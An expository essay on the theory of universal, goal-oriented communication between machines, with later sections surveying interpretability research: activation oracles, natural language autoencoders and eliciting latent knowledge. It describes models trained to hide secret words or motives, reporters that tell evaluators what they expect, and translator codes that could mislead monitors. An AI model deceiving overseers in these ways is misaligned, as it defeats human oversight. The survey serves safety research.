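The theorem assumes that different inputs never share the same evidence, which we can ensure by including a copy of the input in the evidence. It also assumes that no single input has more than a negligible probability, and that the encryption resists every attack of up to $t(k)$ steps, where $t$ grows faster than any polynomial. Under these assumptions, a judge that almost always finds working translators for these helpers needs more than $t(k)$ steps.

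To prove this, we turn a faster judge into an attack on the encryption. An eavesdropper who knows the public key can imitate the helper perfectly, since the helper only encrypts. He runs the judge with this imitation and obtains working translators $f$ and $g$ without seeing the secret key.

He then picks two inputs, $x_0$ and $x_1$, such that $g$ extracts evidence for $x_1$ from an encryption of $f(x_1)$ with probability at least $1/p$, but from an encryption of $f(x_0)$ with at most half that probability. Such a pair exists because evidence for one input is never valid for another. Given an encryption of either $f(x_0)$ or $f(x_1)$, he applies $g$ and guesses $f(x_1)$ if the result is valid evidence for $x_1$. The probability that he guesses $f(x_1)$ is at least $1/(2p)$ higher when the encrypted message is $f(x_1)$ than when it is $f(x_0)$. Secure encryption rules this out, because it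 must hide even which of two known messages it contains.

This result is weaker than the password bound because it shows only that the judge's time grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the translators. For example, if encryption with a $k$-bit key resisted attacks of up to $k^{\log_2 k}$ steps, a 256-bit key would force the judge to spend $2^{64}$ steps, whereas a search through all 256-bit programs takes about $2^{256}$. Juba and Sudan acknowledge that this gap is "tremendous" and leaves room for improvement. A judge might learn the language of a talkative helper much faster than by trying every program.

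The bound also needs a stronger assumption than BPP ≠ PSPACE. If secure public-key encryption exists, then BPP and PSPACE differ, but nobody knows whether the converse holds. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects algorithms found by AI to break some of the cryptosystems now in use. The theorem would still hold, since it applies to any secure scheme, but there would be fewer schemes to apply it to.

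### What the password argument takes for granted

The judge must have only black-box access to the helper, because if it could read the helper's program, it might find the password there. Similarly, researchers who inspect an AI model's weights may learn things they could not learn from its replies. Reading the program would not always be enough, because the program might store only a scrambled version of the password, as many login systems do. The program could still check passwords against this version, but the judge would find it very hard to unscramble.

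This argument requires the class of possible helpers to include one for every password. If the judge knew that the password was one of a thousand words, it would need at most a thousand attempts, however long the words were. Juba and Sudan's definition of a semantically closed class guarantees a helper for every password, and they suggest that a narrower but still reasonable class of languages might allow a faster judge. In *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals Is Equivalent to On-Line Learning*, Juba and Vempala found faster judges for some simple kinds of goal and strategy.

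The helper must also give no hint when a guess is wrong. If it reported how many bits at the start of a guess were correct, the judge could find a 64-bit password one bit at a time, in at most 65 attempts instead of up to $1.8 \times 10^{19}$.

The argument applies to a typical helper in the class as well as to the worst one, because a judge that tries 1 percent of the passwords fails to unlock 99 percent of the helpers.

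### Passwords that nobody meant to set

An obvious objection is that nobody expects a judge to break into a locked machine. If the supercomputer's owner set a password to keep strangers out, the engineer's failure shows that the password works, but it shows little about machines whose designers want people to use them. Juba and Sudan accept this objection in their later paper. They write that users would have been happy with a judge that was fast only with helpers not designed to keep them out, and they look for a definition that excludes locked helpers.

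The objection limits how the theorem applies to friendly helpers, but the proof doesn't depend on the designer's intentions. It requires only a long string that the judge doesn't know and a helper that does nothing useful without it. Ordinary file formats can meet these conditions. Juba and Sudan give the example of PostScript printers, which need a file to begin with "%!PS-Adobe", a string of ten characters, or 80 bits. A judge that knew nothing about printers and tried a billion strings of this length a second would need about 38 million years to try them all. If its programming language already included a command for writing this header, it could find the right prefix within a few attempts.

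## What a trusted third party saves, and what must be trusted

Someone who knew the PostScript standard could tell the judge those ten characters. Juba and Sudan use this kind of help as their benchmark. A trusted third party who knows both languages gives the judge the interpreter, and the judge's running time grows polynomially with the interpreter's length instead of exponentially.

The judge still has to receive the interpreter and run it. Receiving a program of $\ell$ bits takes time proportional to $\ell$. Even if the judge rereads the whole program before each of its $T$ steps, running it takes only about $\ell T$ steps. A one-megabyte printer driver has 8 million bits, which arrive in under a tenth of a second over a connection that carries 100 million bits a second. Searching for the driver instead might mean going through $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ programs, a number with 2.4 million digits.

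Checking is also quick, because the judge has only one candidate to test. In the earlier example, one run of the proof took about a million steps. With 250 runs for each of the two possible answers, the chance of accepting the false one is below one in a million. A laptop that does a billion steps a second needs about half a second for all 500 runs.

A published standard spreads the third party's work over many machines. If each pairing of 50 kinds of computer with 200 kinds of printer needed its own driver, someone would have to write 10,000 drivers. With a common format, each kind of computer and each kind of printer needs one program, or 250 in all.

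Juba and Sudan also list drawbacks of this arrangement. Downloading languages takes time that computers could have spent on useful work, the protocols often introduce errors, and viruses can get in during the download. Interfaces are hard to design because designers have to anticipate everything that two general-purpose computers might do. Protocols also go out of date, so the judge will need the third party again. Juba and Sudan think expecting a protocol to stay fixed is as unreasonable as expecting people to keep to one language forever.

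### What the judge has to trust

We can infer from the proofs in the earlier sections how far the judge must trust the third party. Suppose first that the judge's question has an interactive proof that the helper can supply. The judge can then treat the interpreter it receives as one more candidate. The interpreter and the helper together form a single prover, so the proof's soundness protects the judge even if the third party conspired with the helper and wrote the interpreter to deceive the judge.

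A bad interpreter can therefore only slow the judge down, so the third party does not have to be honest. The judge can limit the delay by dividing its time equally between the interpreter it was offered and its own search. If that interpreter is worthless, the judge takes twice as long as it would have taken alone. It could also accept interpreters from a thousand strangers and would need only one of them to work.

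This holds only if the judge runs the interpreter in isolation, where it cannot read the judge's coin tosses or change anything else on the judge's computer. Soundness doesn't protect the judge's files, only its answer. Printer drivers, for example, often have wide access to the computer, so the risk of viruses remains even if the judge checks every page. The helper must also recover from bad messages, as the definition of "helpful" requires, or one wrong interpreter could do lasting damage.

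Whether the engineer has to trust anyone can depend on the answer she gets. If the supercomputer answers only alarm questions, she can accept an interpreter from anyone as long as it finds her an alarm setting. If she gets only an unproved "no alarm", she has to trust both the supercomputer and whoever wrote the interpreter.

Trust also lets the judge settle questions outside PSPACE, such as the halting problem, where it has no general way to check the answers. But the judge must trust the interpreter as well as the helper, because an interpreter that swaps yes and no turns every true answer into a false one. The judge cannot distinguish this case from one where the interpreter is faithful and the helper lies.

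The hybrid helper, which is reliable only after 51 zeros, shows why the choice of interpreter matters. Suppose one stranger offers an interpreter that adds the zeros and another offers one that does not. The two may return opposite answers to the same question. If the question has a suitable proof, the judge can demand it through each interpreter, but otherwise it can only decide which stranger to believe.

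### The third party, the referee and an opponent

The third party has a different role from the referee, which defines success in the theory. In their second report, Juba and Sudan divide the judge into a controller, which pursues the goal, and an interpreter, which handles communication with the helper. The third party supplies only the interpreter. The referee doesn't translate messages or advise the judge. For a printer, the third party is the programmer who wrote the driver, and the referee is the rule that the printed page must match the document.

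A second prover that competes with the first, as in a debate, tries to show that the first prover's answer is wrong, and the judge has to understand its arguments. By contrast, a third party need not have any view on the question.

### Translators for a model's activations

A language model represents the text it is processing as activations, long lists of numbers that change from layer to layer. Its developers can read every number but do not know what they mean. Researchers have therefore trained other language models to describe activations in ordinary language. In Juba and Sudan's terms, these translators are candidate interpreters, although they translate the helper's internal state instead of its messages. They also require more than black-box access, since someone has to extract the activations.

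Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about activations. The oracle receives an English question containing placeholder symbols, and the researchers add the activations to its internal state at those positions. They trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words before or after the point where the activations were taken. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training took only ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

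Testing the oracles required facts that a model had learned but would not state. One test used 20 models that another team had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading activations. In a test with secret instructions, it scored 59 percent against 52. On two of the three tests of this kind, it also did at least as well as methods that used only the model's text.

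An interpreter that is right 21 percent of the time can be valuable if the judge can check its answers, because a wrong guess then only means another attempt, but it is much less useful otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly, with no indication of which answers are uncertain. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

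### Translating into words and back

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) avoids this requirement by using two models. The verbaliser turns an activation into a short English explanation, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. On a scale where 0 means always predicting the average activation and 1 means perfect recovery, the autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

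The score can keep rising while the explanations degenerate into garbled text, as happened in some early experiments. The researchers prevented this by first training both models on text summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They then checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests the reconstructor relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

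They also tested whether the explanations described something that affected the model's behaviour. While Claude was writing a couplet, the explanation indicated that Claude planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the explanation to refer to a mouse and used the reconstructor to turn this edit into a change in Claude's activations. About half the time, the new rhyme was "mouse" or "house".

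Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test closer to practical oversight. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden motive, and an AI auditor had to discover the motive without seeing the training data. The auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with an autoencoder and in less than 3 percent with other tools. It could follow up leads from the autoencoder by questioning the model.

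The explanations also contain many false details. One, for example, attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. A reader can catch such errors by looking at the text, but has no comparable way to check a claim about the model's reasoning. The reconstructor helps only a little. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

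*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a more basic limit, which is that no reconstruction score can show that the words have their usual meanings. Suppose the verbaliser writes "left" wherever it should write "right" and the reverse, and the reconstructor swaps the words back before recovering the activation. The score is unchanged, but a human reader is misinformed. The same holds for any consistent relabelling. This is Juba and Sudan's example of the swapped words, except that here the reader cares what the words mean.

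Denamganaï then tested how much a reader learns from the explanations. An AI judge had to pick the true description of a conversation from several that differed in one or two details. The judge scored 12 with explanations from one model and about 25 with those from another, on a scale where 0 is the result with mismatched evidence and 100 is a perfect ranking. It scored 92 to 100 when given the conversation itself. The explanations usually identified the right conversation but lacked the details needed to reject a close alternative. A private code did not account for the lower scores.

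An explanation helps most when the text does not already contain the answer. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked a small model to infer an author's age group or native language, or when a book was written. The model did better with explanations of its own activations than with the text, so the explanations must have contained information that the model had but did not report when asked directly. A much stronger model did better still with the text alone, which suggests that a judge gains less from such a translator if it can also have a stronger model read the text.

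Both teams also tested whether explanations reveal that a misleading hint caused a model's answer, which they could check by running the model again without the hint. Bazzani and Mossing found no improvement after early training and suggest that the activations may not contain this information. In the two models that Denamganaï studied, however, the activations did contain it. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of an activation's numbers, could detect the hint's influence, but the translator's explanations never mentioned the hint.

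Researchers disagree about whether more training makes the false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate. Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported details increased, and proposed a different training target that curbs the increase. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded claims that an AI judge could verify and penalised those it could refute. This made the checkable claims more accurate, but when they used these rewards and penalties throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges, since a translator can avoid the penalty by making fewer claims that can be checked.

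### When nobody can check the translator

In most of these tests, the researchers knew the right answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which nobody does, where an AI system protects a diamond in a vault. For each possible plan, the system predicts what a camera will show, and people judge the plan by the predicted video. Some plans would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense have worked out what would happen to the diamond.

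Christiano and colleagues, who worked at the Alignment Research Center, want to train a reporter, an interpreter that uses this internal knowledge to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The obvious method is to train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well:

- The direct translator reports what the system has worked out.
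- The human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree on every training case in which people are right, and differ when a fake diamond looks real. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits those answers better.

The human simulator resembles the hybrid helper because it can pass every test the judge can set and still mislead the judge elsewhere. No trusted third party can supply the direct translator, because nobody yet understands the AI's model of the world well enough. The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, identifies mapping that model to a human's model as the core difficulty.

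The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for solutions. *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the direct translator distinguishes between situations that look the same to a person. The counterexample is a reporter that varies its answers at random.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about this problem. Suppose the people who evaluate an AI make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. An AI that reports its own beliefs and one that predicts the evaluators' verdicts can then both earn the maximum reward. If the training method does not favour one equally capable AI over another, it may produce either. So no method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback is correct.

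Their proof assumes that the AI and its evaluators share a language and divide the world into the same variables, so sharing a language does not solve the problem. As in Juba and Sudan's limit at PSPACE, the difficulty comes from answers that the judge cannot check. But the theorem shows only that training may fail, not how often it does, and it does not rule out methods that examine the AI's internal state.

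Some experiments with such methods have succeeded. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced models that make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the question. Linear probes trained only on questions without "Bob" could recover the correct answers from the activations even when the model's own answers were wrong, as *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) explains. What the probes learned from cases with reliable answers carried over to the others. The researchers could confirm this because they knew all the answers, but the owner of the diamond would not know them.

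*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes varying the quality of a model's oversight during training and telling the model how good the oversight is. In deployment, the model would be told to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The method depends on the model extending the pattern to an evaluator better than any in training. If it instead learned to imitate a slightly better-informed person, its answers might look the same to the people checking them.

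## When the search can be shortened

A judge without a trusted third party has to search for an interpreter, but real helpers may be easier to use than the locked ones in the password argument. The judge may have some idea of what the designer intended, the interpreter may be a simple rule, or a failed attempt may show what went wrong.

### Expectations about the interpreter

Juba and Sudan looked for a definition of "helpful" that would exclude locked helpers. They considered requiring every helper to work with a short interpreter, but a program that is short in the designer's programming language may be longer in the judge's, which could slow the search greatly. They also considered requiring the helper's language to resemble human or programming languages, but they saw no consensus on what makes a language natural.

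They therefore let each side have its own expectations. The designer's expectations are a probability distribution $Q$ over the interpreters that the helper should serve. The helper's benchmark time $t(n)$ is the average time that an interpreter drawn from $Q$ needs to solve the judge's problem, on the hardest inputs of up to $n$ bits. The judge has a distribution $P$ over the interpreters it thinks a typical helper might serve, and it must be able to draw from $P$ efficiently. The agreement between the two distributions is

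$$\alpha(P,Q) = \sum_I \min\{P(I), Q(I)\}.$$

Suppose the designer gives interpreters A, B and C probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, while the judge gives A, B and D probabilities of 10, 40 and 50 percent. The smaller probability is 10 percent for A, 30 percent for B and zero for C and D, which add up to an agreement of 0.4. Agreement ranges from 0, when the distributions have no interpreter in common, to 1, when they are identical.

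Juba and Sudan proved that for a PSPACE-complete problem, each distribution $P$ gives a judge whose expected running time is at most

$$q\big(n, 1/\alpha(P,Q)\big) \cdot t\big(r(n)\big),$$

where $q$ and $r$ are polynomials that depend only on the problem. The polynomial $r$ is there because the questions in an interactive proof can be longer than the original input. The time is now polynomial in the inverse of the agreement, and the interpreter's length no longer appears.

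The judge still works by trial and proof, but it draws its candidates from $P$ instead of going through a list. An interpreter is slow if it needs more than $2/\alpha$ times the benchmark time. By Markov's inequality, slow interpreters have a total probability of at most $\alpha/2$ under $Q$, so they contribute at most $\alpha/2$ to the agreement. The other interpreters contribute at least $\alpha/2$, so $P$ gives them at least that much probability. The judge therefore draws one of them after at most $2/\alpha$ attempts on average. Because $\alpha$ is unknown in advance, the judge increases the number of draws and the time limits in phases. The total running time grows roughly as $1/\alpha^2$, because a lower agreement requires both more draws and longer trials.

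If all the interpreters that the designer planned for are equally fast, $1/\alpha$ draws are enough on average. At one millisecond per trial, the judge needs about a second (a thousand draws) when the agreement is $2^{-10}$, and about 585 million years when it is $2^{-64}$. An agreement of $2^{-10}$ is less than a tenth of one percent, so the two sides can differ about almost everything and still communicate quickly. For example, if the judge gives the PostScript header a probability of one in a thousand, it will find the header after about a thousand draws, even though the header is 80 bits long.

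The judge's expectations about the designer affect only its running time. It still requires a proof, so a bad guess does not lead to a wrong answer.

A judge with no particular expectations might favour short programs, as in the earlier random search, which draws each program of $\ell$ bits with probability about $2^{-\ell}/\ell^2$. If the helper serves only one interpreter of that length, this probability is also the agreement, and the running time is again exponential in $\ell$. For an interpreter of only 53 bits, the agreement is about $2^{-64}$. The password bound therefore still holds, but Juba and Sudan can now attribute it to a mismatch in expectations. A designer should expect few users to guess a random 64-bit password, but may reasonably expect users to guess a familiar string.

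If two engineers disagree about which languages are natural, the judge can also draw from each engineer's distribution half the time. Its agreement with the designer is then at least half what the better distribution alone would give, so the search slows down only by a constant factor.

Different expectations add much less overhead when both sides already share a coding scheme. Sudan describes a result for data compression in which the sender and receiver assign different probabilities to the possible messages. If the two probabilities of each message differ by at most a factor of $2^\Delta$, the average encoded message is longer than the theoretical minimum by at most $2\Delta$ bits plus a constant. A factor of about a thousand therefore adds at most about 20 bits plus the constant. The scheme assumes both sides see the same random bits.

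### Helpers that serve many languages

The designer can raise the agreement by making the helper work with many interpreters. Juba and Sudan construct a helper that works with exponentially many. Each interpreter uses its own problem $\Gamma$, one of the hardest problems solvable with memory proportional to the length of the input. The interpreter rewrites the judge's question as a question about $\Gamma$, then sends a description of $\Gamma$ followed by the rewritten question. The helper uses the description to turn this into a question about the problem it can solve, and sends back the answer. The number of such problems with descriptions of up to $k$ bits grows exponentially with $k$, but each interpreter gets its answer in polynomial time.

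Juba and Sudan compare this helper to a device plugged into a laptop's USB port. The device identifies itself, and the laptop looks up the right instructions in a long list.

All these interpreters must write their announcements in the same fixed language. The judge no longer has to know the language the helper answers in, but it must know how to announce its own language. A standard for announcements is much smaller than one for everything two machines might communicate, but people still have to agree on it.

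Juba and Sudan note that serving a large number of interpreters is only a minimal requirement, since the judge may never draw any of them. In a later survey, Juba writes that nobody knew how to design helpers that work well with natural families of interpreters that a judge could sample, at least for nontrivial goals. Designers can therefore use the theorem as a goal, but it doesn't provide a method for building such helpers.

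### Why some common expectation is unavoidable

Juba and Vempala proved that even a cleverer judge generally needs a distribution that suits all its helpers. Their proof uses a game in which one player picks an interpreter and the other picks a helper from the class. The first player wins if the interpreter makes progress with the helper within a given number of steps.

Suppose that for every distribution over interpreters, the class contains some helper with which a randomly drawn interpreter wins with probability at most $\varepsilon$. By the minimax theorem of game theory, the second player then has a single distribution over helpers that limits every interpreter to a probability of $\varepsilon$. A judge that faces a helper drawn from this distribution gains very little from each attempt. To succeed with probability $\delta$ with every helper in the class, it needs at least

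$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1 + 1/\delta)}$$

attempts. For 64-bit passwords, $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-64}$, so even a 50 percent chance of success takes about $6 \times 10^{18}$ attempts.

This version of the theorem covers judges that fix their list of attempts in advance. Juba and Vempala extend it to judges that adapt, provided the helpers all look the same until the judge makes progress. Locked helpers meet this condition.

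The theorem also holds in reverse. If a judge can succeed half the time within a thousand attempts with every helper in a class, then some distribution over interpreters must have a success rate of about one in 3,000 or better with each of those helpers. So a fast judge for the class is possible only if a common expectation exists, even if the designers never discussed it.

### Learning a simple interpreter

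Juba and Vempala's other approach restricts the interpreter instead. They consider endless goals made up of sessions that last one round. In each session, the judge receives a message and sends a reply, and its sensing function indicates in the next round whether the reply worked. An interpreter for such a goal is a rule that assigns a reply to each incoming message.

Finding the rule is the same task as online learning. An online learner receives a question $x$, predicts $f(x)$ for an unknown rule $f$ from a known class, and then finds out whether it was right. Its mistake bound is the largest number of wrong predictions it can make, over all rules in the class and all sequences of questions. Juba and Vempala proved that a learner with a mistake bound of $m$ can be converted into a universal judge that fails at most $m+1$ times, and that a universal judge that fails at most $m$ times can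 be converted into a learner with a mistake bound of $m$.

To turn a learner into a judge, we treat the working interpreter as the unknown rule and report each failure signal to the learner as a mistake. A failure signal means that the judge's reply differed from the interpreter's, because the interpreter's reply would have worked. A success signal doesn't show that the replies matched, since a different reply may also have worked. The learner must therefore leave its state unchanged after a success, which is an easy modification. The judge may fail one extra time because the definition of sensing allows a single failure to go unreported if no others follow.

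We can turn a judge into a learner by making the learning problem a goal. The environment sends a question $x$, and the session succeeds if the judge replies with $f(x)$.

The equivalence applies to general-purpose judges, which are given only the sensing signals and the class of possible interpreters. A judge given more information about its particular goal might do better.

If each reply is one bit, the judge can make few mistakes. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ possible rules, and the judge always gives the reply that most of the remaining rules would give. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the judge makes at most 100 mistakes. A password cannot cause exponentially many failures, because one bit is too short to contain one. But counting votes among $2^{100}$ rules would take an impossible amount of computation, so the remaining problem is to choose good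 replies quickly.

### Threshold rules and cryptographic limits

Juba and Vempala solve this problem for linear threshold rules. Such a rule multiplies each of the $n$ numbers in the incoming message by a fixed weight and adds the results. It sends 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise.

In the simplest case, the message is a single number and the rule is to reply 1 if the number is at least some threshold $c$ between 1 and 1,024. The judge first assumes that $c$ is 513. If it replies 1 to the number 600 and fails, it learns that $c$ is above 600. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining thresholds, so the judge makes at most ten mistakes.

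With more weights, we can treat the unknown weights and threshold as the coordinates of a point in a space of $n+1$ dimensions. From each mistake, the judge learns on which side of a certain plane the point lies. The judge always guesses near the centre of the remaining region, so each mistake removes a substantial share of the volume. Eventually the region becomes so thin that all its points with whole-number coordinates lie in one plane. The judge then continues the search within that plane, which has one dimension fewer.

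With $n$ weights of $b$ bits each, the number of mistakes is on the order of $n^2(b + \log n)$. For 100 weights of 8 bits, this is on the order of 150,000 mistakes, compared with about $10^{304}$ rules. The number of mistakes does not depend on the size of the numbers in the messages. This result confirmed a conjecture by Goldreich, Juba and Sudan that the overhead could be polynomial for simple enough goals and interpreters.

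The method does not extend far. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can learn Boolean formulas from examples, even if it only has to be right on most future examples. An efficient universal judge for such rules would be able to learn them in this way, so Juba and Vempala conclude that most natural classes of yes-or-no rules have no efficient universal judge. A technique by Peter Auer and Philip Long extends the positive results to longer replies or sessions, but only up to about $\log \log n$ bits or rounds, which is about 3 when $n$ is 1,000.

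Juba gives a more practical example of a simplicity assumption. Suppose a network has switched to a new packet format, but one computer still uses the old format and has to find a program that converts old packets to new ones. Juba assumes that a short patch is enough and that it can process each packet in a single pass with little memory. The judge then searches through short patches instead of complete formats. If the patch is 20 bits long and the complete program for the new format is 1,000 bits long, the number of candidates falls from about $2^{1000}$ to about $2^{20}$. The old format acts as a shared expectation, and the assumption is reasonable because engineers often revise a format instead of starting over.

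### What one wrong bit reveals

A judge can also save time by learning more from its failures. Juba and Vempala show this with linear maps on $n$-bit messages. In a linear map, each bit of the reply has its own fixed selection of bits from the incoming message, and it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The judge knows that the interpreter is a linear map but does not know the selections.

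Suppose the judge learns only whether its whole reply was right, and the environment sends the same nonzero message in every round. For each of the $2^n$ possible replies, some linear map sends the message to that reply. If we choose the right reply at random, each failure rules out only one possibility, so the judge fails $(2^n - 1)/2$ times on average before finding it. Some linear map therefore causes at least that many mistakes.

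Suppose each failure signal also identifies one wrong bit in the reply. A bit has only two values, so the judge learns the correct one, which gives it one equation about the corresponding selection.

We can follow one reply bit through an example with $n = 3$. Suppose the selection is the first and third bits, which we write as 101. The judge starts with the guess 000, which selects no bits.

1. The message is 110. The correct bit is 1, but the judge replies 0. It learns that exactly one of the first two bits belongs to the selection, and changes its guess to 100.
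2. The message is 011. The correct bit is 1, but the judge replies 0 again. It learns that exactly one of the last two bits belongs to the selection. Only 101 and 010 satisfy both equations, and it guesses 010.
3. The message is 100. The correct bit is 1, and the judge replies 0. The first bit must therefore belong to the selection, so the answer is 101.

Each mistake gives an equation that does not follow from the earlier ones, because the guess satisfied those and would otherwise have been right. A selection from $n$ bits has $n$ unknowns, so $n$ mistakes determine it. The judge therefore makes at most $n$ mistakes on each of the reply's $n$ bits, or $n^2$ in total. The judge can solve the equations by Gaussian elimination in about $n^3$ steps per round.

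If the judge saw the whole correct reply after each failure, it would get an equation for all $n$ selections at once, and $n$ mistakes would be enough.

| After a failure, the judge learns | Number of mistakes in the worst case | For $n = 30$ |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the reply was wrong | At least $(2^n - 1)/2$ | About 537 million |
| One wrong bit | At most $n^2$ | 900 |
| The correct reply | At most $n$ | 30 |

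At one mistake per second, 537 million mistakes take 17 years and 900 take 15 minutes.

Even the judge that is told only "right" or "wrong" does much better than a search through all linear maps. A linear map on 30-bit messages takes 900 bits to describe, so there are $2^{900}$ of them. With Auer and Long's technique, the judge makes only about $2^{30}$ mistakes, ignoring factors that grow much more slowly. The exponent is now the length of the reply (30 bits) instead of the length of the interpreter (900 bits).

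*The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Halbertal, 2013) compares learners that see the correct answer with learners that are told only whether they were right. It proves that the second kind makes at most $8|Y|\log|Y|$ times as many mistakes, where $|Y|$ is the number of possible answers, and that this factor is tight up to a logarithm. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) credits the first bound of this form to Auer and Long and proves a similar one for randomized learners. A judge with only a few possible replies therefore loses little by not seeing the right one, but a judge that has to produce a long message can make more mistakes by a factor exponential in the message's length.

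### Where better feedback could come from

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, study feedback given in words. In one example, a learner searches for a hidden sequence of $L$ reasoning steps, with $|S|$ possibilities for each step. They measure difficulty by the length of the longest series of attempts in which earlier feedback always leaves the value of the next attempt uncertain. This length is on the order of $|S|^L$ if the learner finds out only whether the whole sequence is right, $|S|L$ if it also finds out which step is the first wrong one, and $L$ if it also gets a correction for that step. With ten steps and 100 possibilities for each, these expressions equal $10^{20}$, 1,000 and 10.

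Pointing out the first mistake helps because the learner can then settle one step at a time. Similarly, if a locked helper reports how many leading bits of a password are correct, the learner can find the password one bit at a time. Juba and Vempala also note that a judge could handle long sessions if a signal identified the failed round, the interpreter treated each round separately, and the judge could learn the rule for a single round.

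Xu and colleagues assume that the learner can tell which hypotheses are consistent with the feedback. This matters for a judge that doesn't know the helper's language, because it would have to interpret a correction such as "the third bit is wrong" before using it. Xu and colleagues also assume that the feedback is unbiased, which a judge cannot take for granted with a helper it doesn't trust.

The richer feedback therefore has to come from something the judge already understands, such as its own sensors. Sudan's tourist, who cannot speak the local language, must at least recognise her destination, and she would do better if she could also estimate how far away it is. Juba expects real applications to offer signals such as "off by x" instead of just right or wrong. But the abstract theory doesn't determine which signals researchers can feasibly collect, and he says they would have to choose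 a real problem to find out.

### Translation without parallel texts

So far the judge has learned by sending messages and seeing what happens. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask what a listener can learn from recordings alone, such as those of sperm whales. The listener has many texts in an unknown language but no translations. It also has a prior, a program that rates how plausible an English text would be as a translation. It considers a family of possible translators and chooses the one whose translations the prior rates as most plausible overall.

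The illustration uses three Welsh sentences about which fish eats which, and four similar English ones. The word "bwytaodd" appears in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". One Welsh sentence contains "siarc" twice, which matches "shark", the only animal that appears twice in an English sentence. The other word that occurs with "siarc" is "eog", which matches "salmon", and "bennog" must then be "herring". Only one assignment of words fits the pattern of who eats whom.

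In one of the paper's two mathematical models, each language is a network of facts about animals, and the two networks partly agree. The listener's translation error falls as the average number of facts about each animal rises, because fewer wrong translations fit all the facts.

The other model makes no assumption about the structure of the unknown language. It assumes only that some texts are nonsense in both languages, such as a claim to have died three times tomorrow. Suppose a random fraction $\beta$ of all texts is nonsense, and a certain translator mistranslates a fraction $e$ of the recordings. Each recording then exposes the translator with a probability of about $\beta e$, because a mistranslation turns out to be nonsense with probability $\beta$. After $m$ recordings, it remains unexposed with a probability of about $e^{-\beta e m}$, where the first $e$ is the base of natural logarithms.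 If a translator has a description of $\ell$ bits, the family contains up to $2^\ell$ translators, and the listener can expect to rule out all those with an error above roughly

$$\frac{\ell}{\beta m}.$$

The number of recordings the listener needs therefore grows only in proportion to the translator's description length. For 1,000-bit translators, 10 percent nonsense and 1 percent error, their theorem requires about 4.2 million texts from a language with at least 67 million. They also prove a lower bound of the same order, so no method can work with far fewer in the worst case.

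This linear growth is in the amount of data, not computing time. The listener in the example would still have to compare up to $2^{1000}$ translators, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether an efficient method exists. In their experiment with this model, they tried all 100,000 candidates. Even plenty of text may not be enough. If the helper encrypts its replies, as in Juba and Sudan's example, enough messages may determine the secret key in principle, but finding it can still take far too long.

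Goldwasser and colleagues contrast their setting with goal-oriented communication. Their listener doesn't take part in the conversation and has no goal it can verify. They acknowledge that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural, as two speakers might if they swapped "left" and "right". A judge with an untrusted helper also faces the problem that a skilful lie is plausible. But it could shorten its search by trying the most plausible translator first and still demanding a proof.

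### Signs of shared structure in trained models

All these methods work only if real helpers have more in common than the helpers in the theory's broadest class. Some evidence that they do comes from embeddings, the lists of numbers with which AI models represent texts. Two models usually give the same text completely different lists. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a system to translate one model's embeddings into another's, using different texts for each model. The translations were very similar to the second model's own embeddings of the same texts, even when the models differed in design, size and training data. They preserved enough meaning that someone with only a database of embeddings could extract sensitive information about the original documents.

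*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) extends the approach to models that process different kinds of data, again without matched examples. Earlier attempts at this had worked only on a small scale or with averages over whole categories. Both papers draw on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models converge on a shared geometry as they and their training data grow.

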